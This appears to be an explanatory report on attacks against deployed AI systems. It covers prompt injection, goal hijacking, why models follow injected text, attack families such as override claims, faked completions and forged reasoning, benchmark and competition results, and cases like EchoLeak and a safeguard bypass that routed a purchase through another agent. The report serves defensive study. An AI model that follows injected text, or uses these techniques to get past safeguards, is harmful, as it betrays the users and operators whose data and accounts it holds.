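# Security threats to deployed AI systems: prompt injection, goal hijacking and untargeted compromise

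## What a deployed AI system is and what can be attacked

A deployed AI system is an AI model in real use, together with the software, data sources, tools and accounts connected to it. Examples include a customer-service chatbot and a program that reads a person's email and drafts replies. Outsiders can take over such a system by placing text where the model will read it, so that the model follows their instructions instead of its operator's. This attack has been called prompt injection since September 2022. Outsiders can also break into the software around the model as they would any other program on the internet, a kind of attack that is as old as networked computing.

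### The parts of a system

An assistant that handles a company's email is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot send a message or look up yesterday's events on its own, so ordinary software does this for it. A developer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, which set out what the assistant is for and what it must not do. For each request, the software combines these instructions, the conversation so far, a description of the available tools and any documents it has fetched into a single sequence of text. This sequence, called the context window, is the model's only input. Rijo explains in *Explaining prompt injection* (2026) that the sequence has no enforced boundary between the developer's instructions and material the model should only summarise or translate.

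The fetched documents may be web pages, emails, product reviews or support tickets, many of them written by strangers. Many systems also have a memory, made up of notes that the software saves in one session and loads into the context window in a later one. Tools let the system act. The model writes out a request, say to search the web or send an email, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the context window as text. Credentials are the passwords, access keys and logged-in sessions that the tools use, and they limit what the system can reach. All of this runs on servers owned by the operator or a supplier. Some companies add an AI gateway, a server that passes requests from many applications to many models and holds the access keys for them.

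An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, includes in its definition that the outcome of each action informs the next decision. This loop matters for security because any outside text the agent reads can change what it does next, and an agent that browses twenty pages reads far more of it than a chatbot that answers one question. The review locates the danger at trust boundaries, the points where content or authority passes between parties that do not trust each other equally. Text crosses one when it moves from a web page into the context window, or from memory into a new session. An agent's request to a tool also crosses one, as does a package that a developer installs from a public registry.

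### Text and code

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that agents have all the security concerns of ordinary software, such as authentication and code injection, and also face attacks whose input is valid in form but manipulative in meaning. A malware scanner can miss these attacks because it looks for malicious code, and an English sentence asking for last month's invoices contains none.

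The same file can contain both kinds of attack. An agent skill, for example, is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to do a particular job. A malicious skill might contain a sentence that leads the model to upload an access key, or a script that uploads the key as soon as it runs. The script works without anyone having to fool the model. Truong-Le and colleagues count these as separate attacks for this reason, even though the victim downloads a skill in both cases. One kind of attack can also lead to the other. Someone who breaks into a server can rewrite the system prompt, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions as if they were the developer's, and a model that has followed injected text may run an attacker's code.

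The same review extracted 284 distinct attacks from 98 sources. The largest share worked through tools and the connections to them, while prompt injection and action hijacking appeared across the widest range of papers. These counts cover attacks that researchers have described, so they are weak evidence of how often anyone carries out such attacks.

### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types the text in, and indirect if the text reaches the model through a web page, email, file or tool result.

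The direct form came first. The company Preamble privately reported it to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection", according to Rijo. The public heard of it that September, when the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples using GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. He told the model to translate a text that contained an instruction to disregard those directions and produce a mocking phrase, and the model produced the phrase. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) argued that this was a security hole and named it prompt injection, after SQL injection. In SQL injection, a program inserts a user's input into a database command, so a user can type in commands that the database will run. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked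 extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture, because a model takes in instructions and data as the same kind of thing.

Until February 2023, attackers mostly targeted their own chatbot sessions or public bots that anyone could address. That month, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the victim is a user who has done nothing unusual. The paper demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4. In one, a web page contained instructions in text that human visitors couldn't see. When a user opened the page with Bing Chat running in the browser's sidebar, the instructions affected the model. The paper compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. This comparison fairly conveys how much control an attacker might gain, though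 a model follows text far less reliably than a processor follows code.

Greshake and colleagues also sorted the ways of delivering the text, and their list is still useful. An attacker can plant it on a public page or in a code repository, perhaps using search-engine tricks to push the page up the results. An attacker can also send it, for instance by email to an assistant that reads the inbox. Users can introduce it themselves by pasting a passage from a website into a chatbot without looking closely. The text can be hidden in an image, or it can be a short instruction to fetch longer instructions from somewhere else.

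Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, although the two are often grouped together. In a jailbreak, a user tries to remove the restrictions that the model's maker trained into it, typically by inventing a scenario in which the model has no rules. According to *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a jailbreak disguises a harmful request as a harmless one, while an injection disguises a user's input as an instruction from the system. It may be more useful to distinguish them by the user's role, which is attacker in a jailbreak and victim in an indirect injection. An injected request may also break no content rule, since forwarding an email, for example, is an ordinary task for an email assistant. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a model's record of refusing dangerous questions about whether it will forward the wrong email to a stranger. People use the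 terms loosely when an attacker types directly into a chatbot, and Rijo, for example, lists getting around a content rule among the aims of direct injection.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, has put prompt injection first in all three editions of its list for language-model applications, the latest from August 2026. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, reproduces the previous edition's wording, in which direct injections "overwrite" the system prompt and indirect ones manipulate inputs from external sources. "Overwrite" is a little misleading, since the developer's instructions normally stay in the context window and the model stops acting on them. The ranking reflects expert concern rather than recorded damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite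 Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners chose the top entry even though relatively few incidents have been recorded.

### Two meanings of goal hijacking

The term goal hijacking comes from Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, where it has a narrow meaning. The attacker's input replaces the task in an application's prompt, such as correcting grammar, with another, such as printing a particular string. They also studied prompt leaking, in which the attacker gets the application to reveal its hidden instructions. They tried both attacks on 35 prompts taken from OpenAI's page of examples. With the best-performing separator between the normal input and the attack, goal hijacking worked 58.6% of the time on the strongest GPT-3 model they tested, and the best prompt-leaking attack worked 23.6% of the time. Goal hijacking worked in only 13.8% of attempts on the weakest model.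 Plausibly, models that were better at following instructions were also better at following the attacker's, but the tests covered only one family of models, all long obsolete, and the rates are of historical interest only.

An attack that only makes a model print a string is embarrassing at worst, but an agent has a plan and the means to carry it out. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a separate list of risks for agents, drawn up with more than 100 contributors, whose first entry is Agent Goal Hijack. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, OWASP's older LLM list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the agent list applies once the model has tools, memory and downstream consequences. Sotiropoulos, who co-led the work on the agent list, gives the example of an assistant asked to summarise an email thread. Hidden instructions in one message cause the assistant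 to collect earlier messages and attachments and send them out of the company instead.

Perez and Ribeiro treated goal hijacking as one kind of prompt injection, whereas OWASP's newer entry treats prompt injection as one of several routes to goal hijacking, alongside deceptive tool outputs and forged messages from other agents. LatticeFlow AI's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10* describes the hijacking in that entry as manipulation of an agent's objectives, task selection or decision pathways. Treating injection as a means and hijacking as a result is clearest, because either can occur without the other. An injection that leaks the system prompt may leave the task unchanged, and an intruder who edits the system prompt on the server hijacks the goal without injecting anything.

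Sources disagree about what counts as goal hijacking. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures of AI agents, applies OWASP's label whenever an attacker's content redirects the agent's objective, decisions or path of action. Almost any successful injection into an agent would qualify. Truong-Le and colleagues use a stricter definition, limited to attacks that manipulate how an agent selects goals, tracks its task or plans, and they classify ordinary instruction-following hijacks as prompt injection. A count of goal hijacks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses. The stricter class is still important because, according to *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a corrupted objective can spread through planning, delegation and action while the agent's reasoning stays coherent. Someone checking the agent's work step by step may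 find each step sensible.

### How attackers choose their victims

An untargeted attack takes the same form for everyone, and the attacker chooses no victim beforehand. In 2025, an attacker compromised the coding assistant Amazon Q without needing to know who any of its users were. According to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Amazon Q had more than 950,000 installs, which is the number the attack could have reached, not the number that were harmed.

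An opportunistic attacker targets whoever turns out to be reachable and weak. Days after prompt injection got its name, a recruitment start-up released remoteli.io, a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet mentioning remote work. The Twitter users who attacked it had no evident quarrel with the start-up, but the attacks that Willison collected were tailored to the bot. The tweets had to mention remote work to get a reply, and some imitated the label that came before the bot's answers, so that the attacker's next instruction seemed to follow a finished exchange. One user got the bot to reveal its original instructions, which can help attackers write further attacks. An attack can therefore be technically tailored even when its victim is chosen opportunistically. The same is true when an intruder scans the internet for weak servers, finds one, and only then works out how to get further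 into it.

In a targeted attack, the attacker starts by choosing a particular victim. For example, someone who wants a certain law firm's files might send the firm an email with hidden instructions for the assistant that reads its mail. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, would have suited this purpose because a single crafted email could cause data to leave the company without anyone clicking on anything. Whether an attack is targeted depends on how the attacker chose the victim, which can't be reliably inferred from the channel or the level of skill. The same email would be untargeted if it were sent to a million addresses, and even a public web page could be targeted if it were written for the one analyst who is likely to search for it. Wide attacks are attractive because adding a recipient takes almost no extra effort.

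### Who attacks, and for what

The people who attacked the remoteli.io bot were pranksters who wanted a funny screenshot. They got one when the bot threatened to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. Pranksters rarely do much damage, but their success shows how little skill an attack can take.

Site owners have the easiest access because they write the pages that agents read. Some may want AI systems to leave their material alone, and others may want it described favorably. Shopping agents give marketers and online sellers a strong reason to try to get their products recommended. Rijo reports a test from June 2026 in which researchers changed a product's image but not its text or ratings, and an agent's selection rate for it rose from 10% to 76.67%. In related trials, the shopper could still get an acceptable recommendation while a competing seller lost out. A shopper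 in that position has little reason to complain, so this manipulation could go unnoticed for a long time.

Criminals can make money from an AI system in several ways. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents that use tools, lists data theft, fraudulent transactions and the abuse of computing resources as outcomes that attackers seek. It distinguishes these from enablers, such as gaining higher privileges, securing lasting access or compromising a supplier, which mostly make other outcomes possible. An attacker can therefore benefit from breaking into a system that holds nothing worth stealing.

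States want intelligence, and sometimes disruption or influence. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that an attack on an assistant with access to someone's email could be used for surveillance as well as theft, and that a manipulated search assistant could spread disinformation. A state that wants one ministry's correspondence has to reach that ministry, unlike a seller who wants a better ranking and can target any agent it encounters.

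## Why a language model obeys text it was only meant to read

A language model has no separate channel for instructions, so any text that reaches it can affect what it does next. Both a seller who wants a better ranking and a state that wants a ministry's correspondence can exploit this. Training has made many models much less likely to follow a stranger's instructions but has not made this impossible.

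### How separate sources become one sequence

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise a message from a stranger. When the software assembles the context window, it puts a marker before each piece of text to label its role: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the request, and "tool" for anything a tool has fetched. A program called a tokeniser then cuts the combined text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number, so the model receives a single list of numbers.

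The model turns each token's number into a vector, a long list of values, and passes the vectors through many layers of calculation. In each layer, the vector at one position takes in information from earlier positions, whichever source they came from. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, P(next token | all earlier tokens). The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer or tool request is complete.

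The stranger's message has to be among the earlier tokens, because the model can only summarise a message that affects its output. The same calculation that lets the message shape the summary also lets an instruction in the message shape the next tool request. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) identifies this uniform treatment of all input as the structural cause of prompt injection.

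*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that putting instructions in the system prompt and the material to be processed in the user's message did not reliably keep the two apart. Rewording the prompts and training the models further did not make them separate the two reliably while remaining useful. Those models are now old, but their successors still process instructions and data as a single sequence.

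### Role markers and the order of precedence

Markers only help if the model has learned to respond to them. Model makers therefore train models on an instruction hierarchy, which *IH-Benchmark* (2026) defines as a rule for which instruction prevails when sources of different priority conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual order, in which system text outranks user text and user text outranks tool output. The first such training, done on GPT-3.5 in 2024, used three levels and artificially generated conflicts. For example, a user might ask for a translation of a document that contains a request to do something else. The trainers reward the model for translating that request along with the rest of the document.

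*When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that the model's answers in ordinary training data nearly always follow the system prompt, so the model also learns to give system text more influence when nobody is trying to teach it a hierarchy. Correct labelling therefore matters for security, because if faulty software puts a stranger's text under the "system" marker, the training favours that text too.

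After training, a model is less likely to follow an instruction found in a web page, perhaps by a factor of a hundred. But it has learned this from examples, and no rule in the software stops it from following an instruction in a text that differs enough from them. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can internally give too much weight to a lower-priority request instead of preserving the privileged instruction.

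In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked inside models to find out why role markers fail. They took passages of ordinary web text, wrapped each one in every role marker in turn, and trained a simple classifier to recover the role from the model's internal values. Because the passages were the same under every marker, the classifier could learn only the markers' effect on those values. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. The passages containing the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with all the markers removed, and 85% with the whole conversation marked as user text. Text in the style of a role therefore affected the model's internal values much as that role's marker did, and when style and marker conflicted, style had the stronger effect.

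This is a problem for operators, who control the markers but not the style of an attacker's text. In one test, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a fake user command to upload a secret file. Most models uploaded the file in 0–2% of attempts. Adding text that imitated the model's own reasoning raised the rate to 56–70%. Forged reasoning in chat worked 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time after the researchers rewrote the same argument in a plainer style. Across 1,000 further attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most.

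Ye and colleagues also argue that models resist many attacks by recognising familiar patterns. A model may refuse to upload a secrets file because its training included many such attacks, without registering that the request came from a web page. It would then do well on known attacks and badly on new ones, which is a good reason for caution about the test results below.

### The comparison with SQL injection

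Willison hoped to copy the fix for SQL injection, the parameterised query, which works without anyone having to recognise the attack. When a visitor types into a website's search box, for example, the program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database has already determined what the command does, so it treats the text as a value to look up, even if the text would make a valid command.

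In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that comparing the two is dangerous. He had noticed that people experienced in web security often assume the problems are alike. A database handles commands and stored values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Detecting attacks, marking data and training models on which text takes precedence are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks. He concluded that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

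David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". An engineer who compares prompt injection to SQL injection may spend months looking for the correct way to format a prompt, while one who expects the model to be confused at times will ask what an attacker could do with its tools and may decide that the system shouldn't have some of them.

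SQL injection attacks were first described in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, because websites had spread faster than good practice. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications, and this time there is no equivalent of the parameterised query to adopt.

Schneier (2026) states in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but that defenders are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader objected beneath the post that other architectures might not have this weakness. The objection seems fair, since David C's argument also rests on how current models work.

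*ASIDE* (2025) is one attempt at such an architecture. It rotates the vectors of data tokens before the main calculation begins, so the same word has a different starting vector in an instruction than in a document. An attacker can't undo the rotation by changing the style of the text. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without dedicated safety training. But the rest of the model still has to learn what the rotation means, so the rotation is a more reliable label but doesn't provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

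### Families of injected text

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) gave an early formal account of prompt injection attacks in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*. An application sends the model an instruction s together with data x. The attacker wants the model to carry out another instruction s′, perhaps on other data x′, but can change only x. An attack is a function A that replaces x with A(x, s′, x′), so that the model performs the attacker's task when it receives s and the altered data. Known attacks are special cases that differ in their choice of A. Liu and colleagues also used the framework to design a new attack that combined existing ones, and they tested five attacks and ten defences on ten models and seven tasks.

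The simplest choice of A adds only the attacker's instruction to the data and relies on the model's general tendency to carry out requests. An override adds a claim that the earlier instructions no longer apply. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large competition held that year in which overrides of the system prompt were among the most common strategies, and some version of them worked on every model. Some participants added one small exception to the existing rules, while others wrote a complete replacement for the system prompt.

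With a faked completion, the attacker writes what looks like the finished answer to the original task and then adds an instruction. A new request normally follows a finished answer, so the instruction appears where a real one would. The Twitter users who attacked the remoteli.io bot did this by imitating the label before its answers. Participants in the same 2025 competition used a related trick, pretending that a new session had begun under different conditions.

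An appeal to authority presents the text as coming from the user, the developer or an official procedure. Some attackers also promise rewards or threaten punishment. These tactics work, presumably because models learned from human writing in which people usually comply with requests from a superior.

An attacker can also disguise the instruction as a step of the task. A coding agent regularly finds setup commands in the files it reads, so a harmful command can look like another setup step. In one test scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The injected text leads the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Marking email as read is normal for such an assistant, so this kind of attack is hard to spot from the action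 alone.

Attackers can automate the writing of injections. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained one language model to write injections against another, rewarding it for each success. The trained model's injections also worked against models it hadn't been trained against, including GPT-6-Luna. This helps an attacker who doesn't know which model a victim uses.

Most real attempts mix these families. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in their competition by strategy and found that each used about four. Forged reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, compared with about 3.2% for all attempts, so picking the best family gains an attacker only about one percentage point.

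### AgentDojo

Researchers usually compare models in a controlled setting called *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four environments: an office workspace with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. The test pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, Slack has 21 and 5, travel has 20 and 7, and the bank has 16 and 9, which gives 629 cases in total.

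In each case, the injected text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in the body of an email. The agent must work out which tools to use and may take many steps. Afterwards, a short program checks the state of the environment, for example whether money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an effective injection might hijack the judge too.

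AgentDojo reports how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker's goal is met. The paper calls the last figure the "targeted" attack success rate, where "targeted" means that the attacker has a specific goal, not that the attacker chose a particular victim. In 2024, more capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weak models failed to complete the attacker's task even when they attempted it, so the figures should be read together.

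Those 2024 scores are out of date, but the test is still in use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses it to test automatically generated attacks, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) runs 13 models in the test's four environments. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives newer results for 11 open models, from a version of the test that runs on the company's own agent software. Each model faced 949 attacks, all using the same fixed message, written as if it came from the user. With no defensive prompt, the attacks succeeded 43.4% of the time on Inkling 1T, 32.5% on GPT-OSS-120B and 3.1% on Reflection's own model, Beam. They never succeeded on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Kimi K3.

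These rates vary widely even though all the models read a single sequence of tokens, so the missing boundary doesn't determine the success rate. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the predecessor of a model that scored zero, followed the message 17.9% of the time. But a score of zero covers only one message, in a style that has been public since 2024, and attackers can write others. Reflection AI also warns that one model with a low rate, Nemotron 3 Ultra, completed few tasks even without attacks.

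### Two public competitions

Competitions avoid the problem of stale attacks by paying people to find new ones. The earlier of the two ran for a month in March and April 2025 on the security company Gray Swan's platform, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, with successes against every model. Participants could type attacks directly or plant them in outside material, and their goals included getting the agent to leak private records or take prohibited actions.

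*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports average success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. These can't be shares of all attempts, because 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only about 3.4%. Gray Swan gives 1.47% to 6.49% depending on the model, which fits the totals much better. The gap between the direct and indirect rates is large enough to suggest that planted text was the more effective route, although the two kinds of attack had different mixtures of goals. The 27.1% figure is not the chance that an arbitrary planted text works.

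The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one query per goal, the attacks achieved between 20% and 60% of the goals, depending on the model. With ten queries, the rate was close to 100% for most models. Some attacks also transferred, meaning that text written against one model worked on another. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the results, Zou put the share that transferred at 15–50%. Models from the same company tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks, and attacks that worked on the more resistant models transferred most widely.

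Dziemian and colleagues report a newer competition on indirect injection, held in late 2025. In it, 464 participants attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a model's general capability was a poor predictor of its resistance. These rates are lower than those in the earlier competition, but they don't show progress because the models, scenarios and definition of success had all changed.

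The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, while attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also concludes that attacks transfer mainly from robust models to weaker ones. Selection explains part of this, since any text that beats the most robust model has already passed a hard test. An attacker can still benefit by developing a text against the most robust model available and then using it on systems whose models are unknown.

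A few attacks were close to universal. One participant's template, which presented the exchange as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models with only small changes. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports a similar result from another competition, run with the University of California, Berkeley, where the trick that got a false executive approval past an expenses agent also got a supply agent to inflate an order. Lambda sells AI computing services and was describing its own event, so this is weaker evidence than the transfer tests.

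Attackers in the late-2025 competition could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that outside attackers often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and the one model tested both ways was somewhat more resistant with it on. Gray Swan has since held further rounds, most recently in August 2026.

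### What happens over repeated attempts

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time will probably succeed at least once in a hundred independent attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The table compares this formula's predictions, based on the single-attempt rate, with results from real tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for that model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Schneier's post gives figures for later models after 1 and 15 attempts, from a test that The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also attributes to Gray Swan.

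| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted by formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates every time, probably because p is an average over scenarios of very different difficulty. Attacks succeed early in the easy scenarios, and later attempts are left with the hard ones, where they mostly fail. Suppose a model is immune in half of the scenarios and each attempt succeeds 2% of the time in the rest. The average is still 1%, but the chance of success within 100 attempts is about 43%, not the 63% the formula predicts, and it can never exceed 50%.

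Attempts that use the same wording also tend to have the same outcome. In the late-2025 competition, only 0.5–1.3% of attempts against the Claude models succeeded, but texts that had succeeded once worked again on the same model at least half the time. An attacker therefore does much better by resending a text that has worked than one that has failed. People also learn as they go, which can raise the chance of success above the formula's estimate. Attacks on several models in the competition began to succeed more often after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a working template and were reusing it.

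Reflection AI's tests of Beam show how much persistence can matter. A fixed message succeeded in 3.1% of cases, while Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had up to 200 attempts per scenario, succeeded in most scenarios. The two tests used different scenarios, so persistence does not explain the whole gap, but the 3.1% figure alone would leave a buyer badly informed about the risk.

Someone who plants text on a public page gets an attempt at every system that reads it. If 10,000 systems read the page and each has a 0.5% chance of following the text, an average of 50 will be hijacked, whether or not the outcomes are independent. The actual number could be far from 50 if all the systems use the same model, because a text that fails on one will probably fail on most of the others, and a text that works may work on thousands.

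## How a hijacked agent does harm, step by step

A model that follows a stranger's text can do harm only if the system around it holds something worth taking or changing and gives the model a tool to do so. In an invented example, Maya keeps the accounts of a small manufacturer, and her AI assistant can read her email, look up company documents and send messages. She receives an email that looks like an ordinary enquiry about parts. It also contains instructions, in text too faint for her to see, to find the company's supplier contracts and send them to an outside address.

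### From a stranger's email to a lost contract

Delivery is the easiest step. The attacker needs Maya's address and an email that gets past the spam filter. This email has no infected attachment or known bad link for the filter to catch. The attack would end here if the assistant processed only mail from colleagues.

The email then has to reach the model. Maya asks for a summary of her new mail each morning, so the software puts every new message into the context window. An assistant that fetches only messages relevant to a question would load this one only if it matched, so an attacker may write about subjects staff are likely to ask about. Some assistants also check the inbox on a schedule, without being asked. If the software passes on the words without their formatting, the model can still read text that was formatted to be invisible to Maya.

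Next, the model has to follow the attacker's instructions, which the best models now rarely do. The attacker also needs the assistant to finish Maya's summary without mentioning the contracts, because a missing or strange summary would make her look more closely.

If the model follows them, it requests a document search. The software runs the search with Maya's permissions, so it can return only documents she is allowed to open. The attack fails if she has no access to the contracts or if the software asks her to approve the search. Finally, the assistant can send the contracts out only if it is allowed to write to strangers without her approval.

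Suppose the chances of success at these five steps are 90%, 80%, 2%, 90% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier steps worked. Multiplying them gives a 0.65% chance that the contracts leave the company, or about one email in 150. The numbers are invented, but they show why a test result is not the same as the overall risk. AgentDojo, for example, assumes that the injected text reaches the agent and that the agent has the tools the attack needs, so it mostly measures the third step. Reducing any one of the five chances to zero prevents the theft, however readily the model follows injected instructions.

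Superhuman AI, an email assistant, failed in almost exactly this way when the security firm PromptArmor tested it. The testers asked it to summarise recent mail that included one untrusted message containing a prompt injection. The assistant submitted the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical, to a Google Form that the testers, acting as the attacker, had set up.

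An attack can do harm without taking any data out. ReversingLabs describes a laboratory test by Forcepoint X-Labs in which hidden text changed an assistant's email summaries without any sign of tampering. The test used a single unprotected summariser, so it provides little evidence of how often this would work on commercial products. But a false line in Maya's summary about a supplier's new bank account could cost the company more than a leaked contract.

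### The confused deputy

The assistant carries out the attack using permissions it legitimately has, without the attacker logging in to the company's systems or stealing Maya's password. This is why David C compared language models to a confused deputy. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

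Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a protected directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging notes, and one customer named the company's billing file, in the same directory. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

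Hardy could not blame any line of code, because the part that wrote debugging notes had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler extra permission. He concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A customer who wanted debugging notes would have to supply a capability for the output file, and customers had none for the billing file.

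Maya's assistant also has permissions that the stranger lacks, and the document system can't tell on whose behalf it is searching. But capabilities are harder to apply here. The compiler's code fixed which file was for statistics and which was for notes, so each could have its own capability. The assistant, however, decides what to open by reading text, some of it from strangers, and Maya herself may later want it to send a contract to someone outside the company. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells code-security tools, still recommends capabilities for agents. They would probably help most with narrow tasks, where someone can specify in advance what the agent needs.

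An attacker can misuse an agent's authority without injecting any text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attack on Claude for Chrome that Manifold Security demonstrated in work published in July. Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's model act in a user's browser. It waited for a click before running any of its nine built-in tasks but didn't check that a person had clicked. Another installed extension could forge the click and get Claude to read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar.

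An agent can also ask another agent to do something it has been blocked from doing. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports a test by the security company Zenity in which OpenAI's Atlas browser put a tablet in a signed-in user's Amazon cart. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing the purchase, so the researchers had Atlas ask Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, to do it. Rufus bought the tablet, and no injection was needed. Restricting one agent's authority therefore achieves little if that agent can get another to do the same thing.

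### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three features of a system that together let an attacker steal data by fooling its model: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Maya's assistant has all three, since it can open contracts, read strangers' emails and send messages. Removing any one of them would make it much safer, and developers now use several design rules based on this idea.

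Of the three conditions, a way to send data out is the easiest to overlook. A system without an email tool can still leak data if it can load an image from the web, because the address it requests can include stolen text, which the web server's owner can then read in the server's records. A link can leak data the same way if the user clicks it. In another of Willison's examples, a single connector to the code-hosting site GitHub met all three conditions. It let an agent read public bug reports that anyone could write, open private code and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

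Willison lists 14 products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025, in which researchers had found this kind of flaw. The makers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route for sending out stolen data rather than by making the model ignore the malicious instructions. This works for a company that controls its whole product, but it doesn't protect users who combine tools from different suppliers, because each tool may be harmless until the user connects it to the others.

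Willison also wrote that an attacker can "easily" trick a system with all three features, which is less true of the most resistant models in 2026. Checking for these features is still useful for judging what a successful injection could do, though not how often one succeeds. It misses some harms, however. An attacker can falsify a summary without access to private data or a way to send data out, and an unwanted purchase can hurt the user without revealing anything.

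### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's email and files. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from the researchers' account.

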